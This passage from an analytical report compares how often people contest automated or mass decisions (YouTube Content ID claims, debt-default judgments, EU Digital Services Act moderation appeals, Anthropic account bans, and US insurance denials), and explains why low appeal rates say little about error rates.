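| Formal removals after a dispute | 38,864 | 54 |
| Counter-notices | about 3,460 | 5 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 35 | fewer than 0.05 |

By 2025 claims were arriving about 70 percent faster than in that half-year, but uploaders were disputing nearly the same share of them. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of that year's claims, which numbered over 2.2 billion. They won more than 65 percent of the disputes, typically because the claimant released the claim or did not answer in time. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports 2,502,941,368 claims, of which uploaders disputed 12,840,608, or 0.51 percent. They won 67 percent of those disputes. Some who lost appealed,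 and 75 percent of the appeals succeeded. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the rightsholder had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1 percent of those ended in a lawsuit.

The success rate is high partly because a claim lapses unless the rightsholder responds to the dispute. Making an automatic claim takes none of the rightsholder's time, but defending it takes a little, and many rightsholders evidently decide that it is not worth the trouble. In a small study of 29 disputes, Berkowitz (2023) found that rightsholders released eight claims and let the other 21 expire. Some of those claims may have been valid, just as some people who never answer a debt collector's lawsuit do not owe the money.

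In 2025, uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9 percent of formal removals requested through the public web form, which anyone with a YouTube account can use. That is about 19 times the rate at which they disputed Content ID claims, even though a counter-notice carries much greater legal risk. One likely reason is that a removal takes down the whole video and puts a strike against the channel, while most Content ID claims take only advertising income, which for many small channels is little or nothing.

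Another reason is that more of the web-form requests are bad. YouTube judged that over 8 percent of the videos reported through the form in the first half of 2021 faced probably false ownership claims, a rate more than 30 times higher than for its restricted-access tools. Uploaders also objected less often to removals made through those tools. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* gives counter-notice rates for that period of 5.2 percent for the public form, 1.9 percent for a similar form that only selected rightsholders can use, and 1.3 percent for a tool that finds copies of creators' videos.

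According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed One Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in Six Months* (2024), the rate for the public form had reached 7.5 percent by the second half of 2023. It rose to 9.9 percent in 2025, but YouTube's estimate of abusive requests did not rise with it, and was just over 6 percent that year. The increase may therefore be due more to uploaders' willingness to object than to worse notices.

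### What a low dispute rate means

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's First Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) interprets the low number of disputes as a sign that few claims are unjustified. Uploaders object more often under the YouTube tools where abuse is more common, which gives this view some support. The digital-rights nonprofit EFF disagrees with YouTube's favourable account of its system. It points out that creators angry about a claim have no comparable site to move to, so their continued uploading does not mean that they are satisfied.

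The totals cannot settle this disagreement because, as with the insurers' refusals, too few claims are challenged. In 2025 initial disputes lifted about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 percent of all claims. Even if every dispute had the right outcome, between 0.35 percent and 99.8 percent of claims could be wrong. The lower limit is itself uncertain, since claimants often let a claim expire without deciding whether it was correct.

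In 2024 uploaders disputed 0.54 percent of automatic claims on YouTube and 1.13 percent of those that rightsholders made by hand. YouTube says its software can miss a video that uses a work only briefly, which is one reason rightsholders search by hand. A short excerpt is more likely to be fair use, so manual claims may be wrong more often. But software cannot assess fair use at all, and uploaders may dispute manual claims more often because they are more annoyed to lose a video's income over a few seconds of music. Manual claims also made up only about 0.3 percent of the total, so automatic claims could account for nearly all the mistakes even if each one was less likely to be wrong.

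A single bad reference file can produce many mistaken claims. A news channel once submitted its broadcast of public-domain Mars rover footage to Content ID, and the system made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA, which had filmed it.

*Out of Tune*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, tests Content ID independently, without relying on people to object. The researchers uploaded several thousand private videos containing music whose legal status they knew. Content ID claimed 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 percent of those it should have claimed. The researchers blame the wrongful claims on copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to, and much of the imbalance on YouTube's rules about who may use the system.

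The 45 percent is the share of free uploads that were claimed, not the share of claims that are wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 uploads with music are free for anyone to use. At the rates in the test, Content ID would claim 45 of them and 495 of the 900 protected ones, so about 8 percent of its claims would be wrong. If disputes lifted 0.35 percent of all claims, all of them wrong, they would correct only about 4 percent of the errors. Nobody knows the real proportion of free music, and the test uploads were not a random sample of what people post. But the example shows that a dispute rate of half a percent is compatible with millions of uncorrected mistakes a week.

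Dispute figures also leave out videos that creators never post. For *We Learn Through Mistakes*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) interviewed social media creators about copyright enforcement in the context of new European rules. Most said they censored themselves, avoided certain material or changed their work before uploading it. Fear of penalties and the inability to use appeals influenced these choices. The Digital Services Act gives users in the European Union additional rights of appeal, but an appeal cannot restore a video that its creator decided not to make.

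### Fair use in court

A counter-notice can restore a video without anyone deciding whether it was lawful. The parties need a court to decide that. In a fair-use case, the judge considers the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. The judge has no formula for combining these factors and may consider others. In one case against Georgia State University, the judge took 213 pages to analyze 48 uses.

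This uncertainty makes the defence hard to rely on. Suppose a film critic's video would earn $300, and the critic is 95 percent sure that a counter-notice would restore it, so the counter-notice is worth $285 on average. If filing it also carries a 1 in 200 chance of a lawsuit that would cost $100,000 to defend, the average legal cost is $500, and the critic will leave the video offline. The risk of a lawsuit can therefore deter people even when lawsuits are very rare.

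In 2007 the record company Universal had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her small son dancing to a Prince song. She sent a counter-notice, and the video came back after about six weeks. She then sued Universal for misrepresentation, with free help from EFF's lawyers. An appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that they need only honestly believe the use is not fair, even if a court would disagree. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after the removal, and few people could keep up a lawsuit over a home video for that long without free lawyers.

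Since 2022 the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims body at the Copyright Office, has offered a cheaper way to resolve disputes worth up to $30,000. But participation is voluntary, so a company can decline if the cost of federal court gives it an advantage.

### Judgments by default

In debt-collection cases, most defendants never present a defence. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a US research organization, examined the available court data in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020). More than 70 percent of these lawsuits ended in a default judgment, which a court gives to the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. Fewer than 10 percent of defendants had a lawyer, compared with nearly all plaintiffs.

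A defendant in a debt case usually has a few weeks to file a written answer. If the defendant doesn't file one, the creditor can often win the full amount claimed without showing that the debt is genuine, and can then take money from the defendant's wages or bank account. The defendant may have already paid, be the wrong person, or owe a debt too old to sue over, but courts generally don't look for these defences themselves. On YouTube, by contrast, a claim lapses if the claimant ignores a dispute.

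Many people who default do owe the money, and some stay away because they have no defence, so the default rate is not an error rate. Still, there are signs that errors are common. In a 2013 study of companies that buy old debts, the US Federal Trade Commission found that consumers disputed about 3 percent of the debts, and that the companies verified only about half of those. An unverified debt may still be real, but a creditor that cannot verify a debt when asked would have trouble proving it in court, though it rarely has to after a default judgment.

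### Lawsuits and legal demands against critics

A plaintiff can silence a critic without winning in court, because the critic must pay to present even an excellent defence, such as that the statement was true. Lawyers call a case brought for this purpose a SLAPP, a "strategic lawsuit against public participation". In 2015 the magazine *Mother Jones* won a defamation case brought by Frank VanderSloot, a wealthy political donor. The magazine said the case had cost it and its insurer at least $2.5 million. A critic with less money might reasonably have withdrawn the article.

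Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to make the defence cheaper. California's 1992 law lets a defendant ask the court to dismiss a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff then has to show that the claim has a reasonable chance of success. Meanwhile, the costly exchange of documents and testimony normally stops, and a defendant who wins recovers legal fees from the plaintiff. But the defendant still has to find a lawyer and file the motion, normally within 60 days, and a critic who gives in to a threatening letter never gets to use the procedure. Protection varies between US states. A 2024 European Union directive requires similar safeguards, but only for cases with a cross-border element.

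In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. It sent them as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. One recipient was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, California's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he and his wife were having dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

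Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with him. Encode said it had received no money from Musk. OpenAI had good reason to ask whether Musk, who had sued it, was also paying for the campaign against it, but it is harder to see why that would require a nonprofit's conversations with legislators about a separate bill.

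A subpoena can be expensive even for an organization that nobody is suing, because the recipient has to search its files, work out which requests are too broad and object in time. Encode objected and refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. The safeguard worked, but Encode had a staff lawyer who could use it.

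## Appeals against content removals and account bans

The European Union's Digital Services Act spares users most of the burdens that deter Americans from filing counter-notices. Someone in the EU who loses a post or an account can usually object without paying a fee, swearing an oath or agreeing to face a lawsuit. The Act has applied in full since February 2024, and users have since won tens of millions of appeals to the platforms. But very few users take their cases to the independent bodies that the Act created, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has carried out few of those bodies' decisions.

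### The four steps

The first safeguard is automatic. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, limits its reach or stops it earning money must send the user a "statement of reasons" and explain how to contest the decision. Maynard explains in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that the platform also files a copy, without personal details, in the European Commission's public database.

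The user has to start every later step. Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform, which must reconsider its decision and cannot rely on software alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine of these bodies in eight countries. The user can also go to court without trying the other steps first.

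| Step | Who starts it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | The platform | The platform |
| Internal complaint | The user | The platform |
| External review | The user | The platform, though Hungary's body also charges users a small filing fee |
| Court | The user | The user, at least at first |

People who report a post that the platform then leaves up have the same rights as people whose posts it removes.

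Appeals Centre Europe, one of the external bodies, is a Dublin nonprofit that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The user fills in a short form in one of seven languages. The centre checks that it can take the case, asks the platform for the content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules. This took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). The platform must deal with the centre in good faith but does not have to obey the decision.

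### How many decisions users contest

Users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission did not say how many decisions the platforms made in that time. Figures in Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* imply that platforms filed about 3.68 billion statements of reasons in the Commission's database in the second half of 2025. At that pace, they would have filed nearly 15 billion in two years, and users would have contested about 1.1 percent of the decisions. Maynard elsewhere puts the number of statements at a couple of billion a month, which would lower the rate to about 0.3 percent.

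By the second half of 2025, the largest platforms had begun to report complaints in a common format, which allows a better estimate for that period. Maynard added up their reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

| Second half of 2025 | Number | Per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of reasons | 3,678,015,417 | 1,000,000 |
| Internal complaints decided | 45,325,694 | 12,323 |
| Internal complaints won, at least in part | about 17.7 million | about 4,800 |
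| External disputes filed | 14,989 | 4.1 |
| External disputes won | 6,641 | 1.8 |

The number of complaints fits the Commission's count, which averages 41 million per half-year. The reversal rate of 39.1 percent is higher than the Commission's 30 percent. One possible reason is that it excludes another 17.8 million complaints that Google Search reported without saying how it decided them. Counting none of those as reversals would lower the rate to 28 percent.

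Users may also be winning more often. A Commission spokesperson said that users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 and won 35 percent of the time, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. A year later, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram decided nearly 31 million complaints and reversed their decisions in about 41 percent of them. The later figures may include complaints about things other than removals.

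A single invocation rate for the whole EU is misleading, because Google Shopping accounts for more than half of all statements of reasons. Most of them are notices to merchants that Google has delisted a product. The table divides each service's complaints by the number of decisions the service made on its own initiative to enforce its own rules.

| Service | Decisions | Complaints | Complaints per 100 decisions | Share reversed |
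|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 8.7 million | 15.5 | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 9.6% |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 46.2% |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 6.6 million | 3.9 | 30.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2,172.9 million | 2.3 million | 0.1 | 90.3% |

These rates are rough because they count only decisions that enforce the platform's rules, while the complaints may include some about decisions that enforce the law or about posts the platform left up. Even so, users of the four social platforms object much more often than uploaders dispute Content ID claims, probably partly because these users often stand to lose a whole post.

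The reversal rate is a poor guide to how often platforms are wrong, although Maynard calls it "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". Google Shopping reversed nine in ten of the decisions that merchants contested, but merchants contested only one in a thousand, and they probably picked the clearest mistakes. Even for Instagram, which has the highest invocation rate in the table, the share of listed decisions that were wrong could be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent, assuming that every complaint concerned one of those decisions and that Instagram judged every complaint correctly.

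Article 23 also requires platforms to temporarily stop handling complaints from people who keep filing plainly unfounded ones. Platforms imposed about 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of them, roughly one for every five complaints it decided. Platforms suspended only 438 people for filing unfounded reports about other people's posts. YouTube may receive an unusual number of automated junk complaints, or it may count suspensions differently from other platforms. The Commission's announcement gives no total to compare with these figures.

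Outside checks on the platforms' procedures have been unfavourable. KPMG, an accounting firm that compared the independent audits required by the Act, found that auditors gave negative opinions most often on content moderation duties, including complaint handling and the suspension rules. In January 2026 a question to the Commission, published in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), concerned how it enforces the ban on deciding complaints by software alone. The question cited *Rights without reach* (2025) by HateAid, an organization that works against online abuse and had spent more than a year filing reports, complaints and disputes to test the new rights. Human review of all 45 million complaints, at one minute each, would have taken more than 800 people working full time for the half-year. The largest platforms could afford that, but a minute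 is little time to examine a disputed post.

### Why so few disputes reach an external body

Users filed about one external dispute for every 1,800 internal complaints they lost. External review is free almost everywhere, so fees can't explain the gap. Many users have never heard of external review, although platforms are legally required to tell them about it. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), in August 2025 only 36 percent of the people who brought a dispute to the centre had learned of it from a platform. For people who had reported a post, TikTok at that time mentioned external review in small grey text at the bottom of the screen. Facebook and Instagram described it on a help page and during internal appeals, but not in their statements of reasons. Pinterest users filed eight eligible disputes in seven months.

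Use is growing quickly from this low base. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because organizations filed in bulk and partly because the centre chose to accept more kinds of dispute.

Users also have to learn what each body will accept. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and only 12,400 were eligible. It does not take cases about copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts, for example. User Rights, a body in Berlin, rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and about half of those rejections were for cases that fell outside Article 21. A person who has already lost an internal complaint therefore has about an even chance of getting no ruling from either body.

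### What happens when users win

The platforms lost 85.5 percent of the 7,770 external disputes decided in the second half of 2025. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may go further, or that the platforms may be too easy on themselves in their own reviews. A third explanation probably matters more, which is that external bodies decide many disputes without seeing the content. If a platform does not supply it within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can issue a "default decision" for the user. Most of its decisions are of this kind:

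| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Against the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Against the platform, by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The platforms lost 88 percent of all these cases but only 59 percent of those the centre could examine. The second figure is closer to the Commission's finding that external bodies overturned 52 percent of closed cases in the first half of 2025. The centre disagreed with 52 percent of the removals it reviewed, 63 percent of the decisions to leave a post up, and 35 percent of the account suspensions. These percentages cover only cases that users chose to file and whose content was available to review. If platforms hand over content more readily when they expect to win, the percentages would be lower as a result.

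User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the cases it concluded in 2025. This figure includes cases that users won on procedural grounds. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights decided 66 percent of cases without the necessary information, nearly always in the user's favor. When it conducted a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1 percent of the time.

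Complainants who win often see no change. User Rights measured how often complainants got what they wanted, either because the platform backed down early or because it carried out a decision in their favour. The rate was 69 percent at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and below 7 percent at Meta's platforms.

These figures come from an interested party. Eder and four colleagues wrote the survey. Two of the five work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. Platforms pay the external bodies' costs, so User Rights gains if more people bring disputes. In the survey, they argue that platforms should cooperate more with bodies like User Rights.

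Appeals Centre Europe's figures nevertheless suggest something similar about Meta. By the end of August 2025, the centre had decided about 1,000 disputes against Facebook and Instagram, including defaults, and Meta had reported carrying out about 100 decisions. Meta had accepted about half of the decisions it had responded to. But the centre had issued more than half of its decisions in August, so Meta had little time to respond to many of them.

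### Why platforms withhold the content

Appeals against account suspensions depend heavily on the platform's cooperation. Users asked Appeals Centre Europe to review more than 14,000 suspensions, and more than 5,000 of these requests were eligible. By the end of March 2026, the centre had received the content for fewer than 150. Nearly everyone else could get only a default decision.

A banned user who wins by default gets a ruling that the platform can ignore, unlike a creditor who wins a debt case the same way. The ruling also includes no finding that the ban was wrong. Hughes (2026), who runs the centre, writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that frustrated users contact it about this every week.

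Some of the causes are technical. To review a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, and sometimes send only the user's profile bio. Meta gives users a reference number that leads directly to many of its decisions, but TikTok's staff had to search for decisions by hand in the centre's first year. An Austrian body, RTR, reported that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered about 44 percent of its admissible cases.

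Some platforms also argue that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside Article 21, which the centre disputes. YouTube gave the centre no content in the first reporting period, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. A YouTube spokesperson replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, and pointed to YouTube's own appeal system, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube also "strongly" disputed the findings because the centre had not reviewed all the content, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. This objection is odd, since the centre could not review content that YouTube had withheld. The privacy concern is more reasonable, because a suspended account may contain other people's messages and pictures. YouTube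 and the centre later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first material, though it still maintains that the Act does not cover comments.

Whatever their motive, platforms have an incentive to withhold content. Finding an old post takes staff time, and the post may prove the platform wrong. If the platform sends nothing, it loses the case, but it need not carry out the decision and owes at most the centre's fee. A regulator could change this by treating routine silence as a failure to engage in good faith. The Commission has issued preliminary findings on platforms' appeal procedures, and fines under the Act can reach 6 percent of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). The platforms, external bodies and regulators are also negotiating common standards for sharing content.

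Help with filing does not solve this problem. Three organizations that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 disputes about posts that the centre was able to review. They had the knowledge and staff that most individuals lack. The centre agreed with them 68 percent of the time, but it knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then carried out the decision. Their filings still have some use as evidence, because the centre passed its findings to the Commission and the national regulators, who can require a platform to deal with a recurring failure.

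### Account bans at AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of appeals. It lists possible reasons for a ban, including repeated violations of its usage policy and creating an account from an unsupported country. To appeal, a banned user has to log in to the account and fill in a form, and Anthropic has warned that replies are slower than normal.

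Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub* (2026). The table compares this with what Anthropic reported for the previous three half-years, starting with the second half of 2024.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
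| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The last column shows successful appeals as a share of appeals filed, because Anthropic does not say how many it has decided. If many were still pending in June 2026, users won more than 10.6 percent of the decided ones. The early periods may also not be fully comparable with the later ones, because in 2025 Anthropic described the bans as responses to violations of its usage policy, and by January 2026 its description also covered its terms of service and its rules on supported countries.

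If every successful appeal was justified, at least 0.4 percent of the bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong. If Anthropic also rejected only unjustified appeals, at most 97 percent were wrong. The appeal rate may be low because most banned accounts belong to bots and fraudsters, who know why they were banned and can open new accounts. It may also be low because many belong to people whom Anthropic wrongly banned and who gave up or never expected an answer.

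The share of wrongful bans that appeals corrected depends heavily on how many of the banned accounts were bots. Suppose that people who appealed were as likely to have been wrongly banned as those who didn't, and that Anthropic judged every appeal correctly. If 90 percent of the banned accounts were bots that never appeal, the other 1.14 million belonged to people, of whom about 120,000 were wrongly banned. Anthropic's 42,000 reversals would then have corrected 35 percent of its mistakes. If none of the accounts were bots, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million people and corrected 3.5 percent of its mistakes.

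The total certainly includes bots, and because it is a count of accounts, one person can appear several times. In an online discussion copied at Hacker Q&A, a user reported losing five accounts on one device at once. But bots that never appeal cannot explain why bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the additional bans had affected only such bots, the appeal rate would have fallen to about 0.5 percent. It stayed almost the same, and the share of successful appeals more than tripled.

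The simplest interpretation is that Anthropic's detection caught many more legitimate users along with the abusers. Alternatively, fraudsters may have started to appeal because the form takes little effort, though this would normally lower the success rate. Anthropic may also have become more willing to restore accounts, or better at recognizing its mistakes. Customer growth could increase both bans and appeals, but would not by itself make appeals more successful.

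Wronged users may also have little reason to appeal. Someone who used the free version occasionally can switch to another chatbot in a minute, so even a short form may not be worth the trouble. A developer whose business runs on Claude has much more to lose. The campaign group No AI Lockout describes users' only route as "a form and silence", and another user in the online discussion complained that they could reach only a chatbot. Some people clearly found the process useless, but these accounts don't show how many. Anthropic could answer much of the question by publishing appeal rates separately for paying customers and for each reason for a ban, and by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

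The Digital Services Act gives European users of Claude only limited help. It covers only some of the service's features, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), and Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about chatbots.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, doesn't publish a comparable headline figure. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but none for bans or appeals. The company generally lets users appeal when it closes their accounts, and a person reviews the appeal, according to its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024. Its EU complaint figures for 2025 are in separate data files. OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Dividing complaints by enforcement totals would therefore understate the share of banned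 users who appeal.

The campaign group CCDH tested how OpenAI handles the opposite kind of complaint, in which a user reports harmful content. It set up an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported answers from ChatGPT through the company's EU form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and did not involve a ban.

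In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings stricter duties from January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. Google already reports under the stricter rules, but Maynard's tables of its filings don't list its chatbot, Gemini, separately. They list Search, Shopping, YouTube, Maps and Play, plus a combined entry for multiple services, so they don't show how many Gemini users lose access or how many of those appeal.

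## Appeals against automated insurance and benefit decisions

A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home, or a worker whom the state accuses of fraud, has far more to lose than a banned chatbot user, who can usually switch to another chatbot. One would expect people with more at stake to appeal much more often, and some do. Patients in private Medicare plans appeal more than one in ten refusals of treatment, but Americans with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appeal only about three in every thousand refused claims. Neither figure separates refusals made by software from those made by people.

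### From refusal to external review

Suppose a woman with a HealthCare.gov plan has an MRI scan, and her insurer refuses to pay because it considers the scan medically unnecessary. The refusal letter must give the reason and explain how to appeal. Federal rules set the deadlines:

| Step | Her deadline | Deadline for a decision | What she sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | 180 days after the refusal | 60 days (30 if the care is still to come, 72 hours if it is urgent) | A form or letter, her medical records and, ideally, a letter from her doctor |
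| External review | Four months after losing the internal appeal | 45 days (72 hours if urgent) | A request, the insurer's final refusal and any new evidence |

The insurer must give the internal appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. The external reviewer is independent, charges her $25 at most, and can force the insurer to pay. But external review mainly covers disputes about medical judgment. If the insurer had refused because her policy excluded the service, she would usually have to go to court or complain to a regulator.

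The patient normally files the appeal or authorizes someone else to, although in urgent cases her doctor can file for her. Her best evidence is often a letter from the doctor, which she has to persuade a busy office to write. If the insurer refused the claim because of a wrong billing code, she may not need to appeal, because the doctor's office can correct and resubmit it.

### HealthCare.gov plans

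The health research organization KFF analyzed insurers' reports to the federal government in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 19 percent of claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks. The appeal totals are minimums because the government withholds any insurer's count below 10.

| Claims in 2024 | Number | Per million denials |
|---|---|---|
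| Denied | about 85 million | 1,000,000 |
| Appealed to the insurer | at least 262,982 | 3,100 |
| Denied again on appeal | 165,863 | 1,950 |
| Appealed externally | at least 5,881 | 69 |

KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials that patients appealed, though its own counts give 63 percent. With either figure, appeals reversed only about one in a thousand denials overall.

Most insured adults don't know about the second step, an appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40 percent believed they had a legal right to this appeal, and 51 percent were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34 percent believed they had it.

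The low appeal rate overstates patients' passivity, because many denied claims give patients nothing to complain about. Of the reasons insurers gave for denials, 36 percent were "other", 25 percent were administrative problems such as duplicate claims and missing information, and only 5 percent were lack of medical necessity. The insurers' trade group AHIP says most denials result from faulty or duplicate claims or from treatments that are unproven or not covered by the policy, according to Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*.

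KFF's total of denied claims leaves out those that an insurer first refused and then paid after the doctor resubmitted them. About 6 percent of in-network claims needed resubmission in 2023 (Lo, Long and colleagues, 2025, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*). But if the doctor's office files a new claim instead of resubmitting the original, the original still counts as denied even when the insurer pays the new one.

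If 5 percent of the denied claims, or about 4.25 million, were disputes about medical necessity, and every appeal concerned one of them, patients would have appealed about 6 percent of the denials worth contesting. That is 20 times the rate for all denied claims. The estimate is rough because insurers can give several reasons for denying one claim. Appeals were also uncommon in KFF's survey, where one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

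The success rate is also less reliable than it looks. In 2023 patients appealed 376,508 denials, and insurers upheld 56 percent of them. Within a year, appeals fell by 30 percent and succeeded less often, while the number of denials hardly changed. This may partly be because a different set of insurers reported. In California's marketplace, insurers upheld about 40 percent of denials on appeal in 2023, but 61 percent when Lo and colleagues excluded one company.

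### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that replace Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly all their members need the insurer to approve expensive care in advance, which is called prior authorization. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows a very different pattern of appeals.

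| 2024 | HealthCare.gov claims | Medicare Advantage prior authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | about 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Share appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Appeals that changed the decision | 34–37% | 80.7% |
| Share of all denials reversed on appeal | 0.1% | 9.3% |

The biggest difference is that the Medicare patients have not yet received the care. The woman with the MRI scan has already had it and is disputing a bill, which may be the hospital's responsibility. A man waiting for chemotherapy needs a decision now, and his doctor, who wants to treat him, can appeal without being formally appointed as his representative. The doctor's office knows the procedure and has the records. Prior authorization denials also involve medical questions more often, and duplicates or typing errors less often.

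The high success rate doesn't prove that four in five denials were wrong. KFF points out that the doctor may have supplied a document on appeal that was missing from the first request, so the insurer may have been right to refuse that request. The 80.7 percent also includes partial reversals. And an insurer may give in because fighting costs more than paying, much as rightsholders on YouTube let disputed claims lapse.

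Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of the 4.1 million denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent. These patients appeal nearly 40 times as often as marketplace customers, but still too rarely to narrow the range further.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorization for only a few services. In 2022 patients and providers appealed 6.4 percent of its denials and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. In Medicare Advantage they appeal a larger share of denials and win far more often. If people were only picking their strongest cases, the program with fewer appeals should have the higher success rate. The difference therefore suggests that Medicare Advantage insurers refuse more requests they later find they should grant, whether through bad decisions or missing paperwork. However, the two programs review different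 services. Traditional Medicare checks some procedures that are often cosmetic, and its appeals over medical equipment succeeded 63.9 percent of the time.

Appeal and reversal rates also vary widely among insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6 percent of denials, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9 percent. Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the denials that members appealed, compared with 51 percent at Kaiser. UnitedHealth denied the largest share of requests, 12.8 percent.

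### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth is also the defendant in the best-known case about an algorithm and denied care. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient leaving hospital will need to stay in a nursing facility. The software compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients.

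Patients and the families of patients who have died are suing UnitedHealth on behalf of everyone who lost Medicare Advantage benefits because of software that predicts the length of patients' stays. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth let the software overrule patients' doctors, told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and disciplined those who didn't. It also alleges that the company knew the software was wrong 90 percent of the time and kept using it because only about 0.2 percent of patients would appeal.

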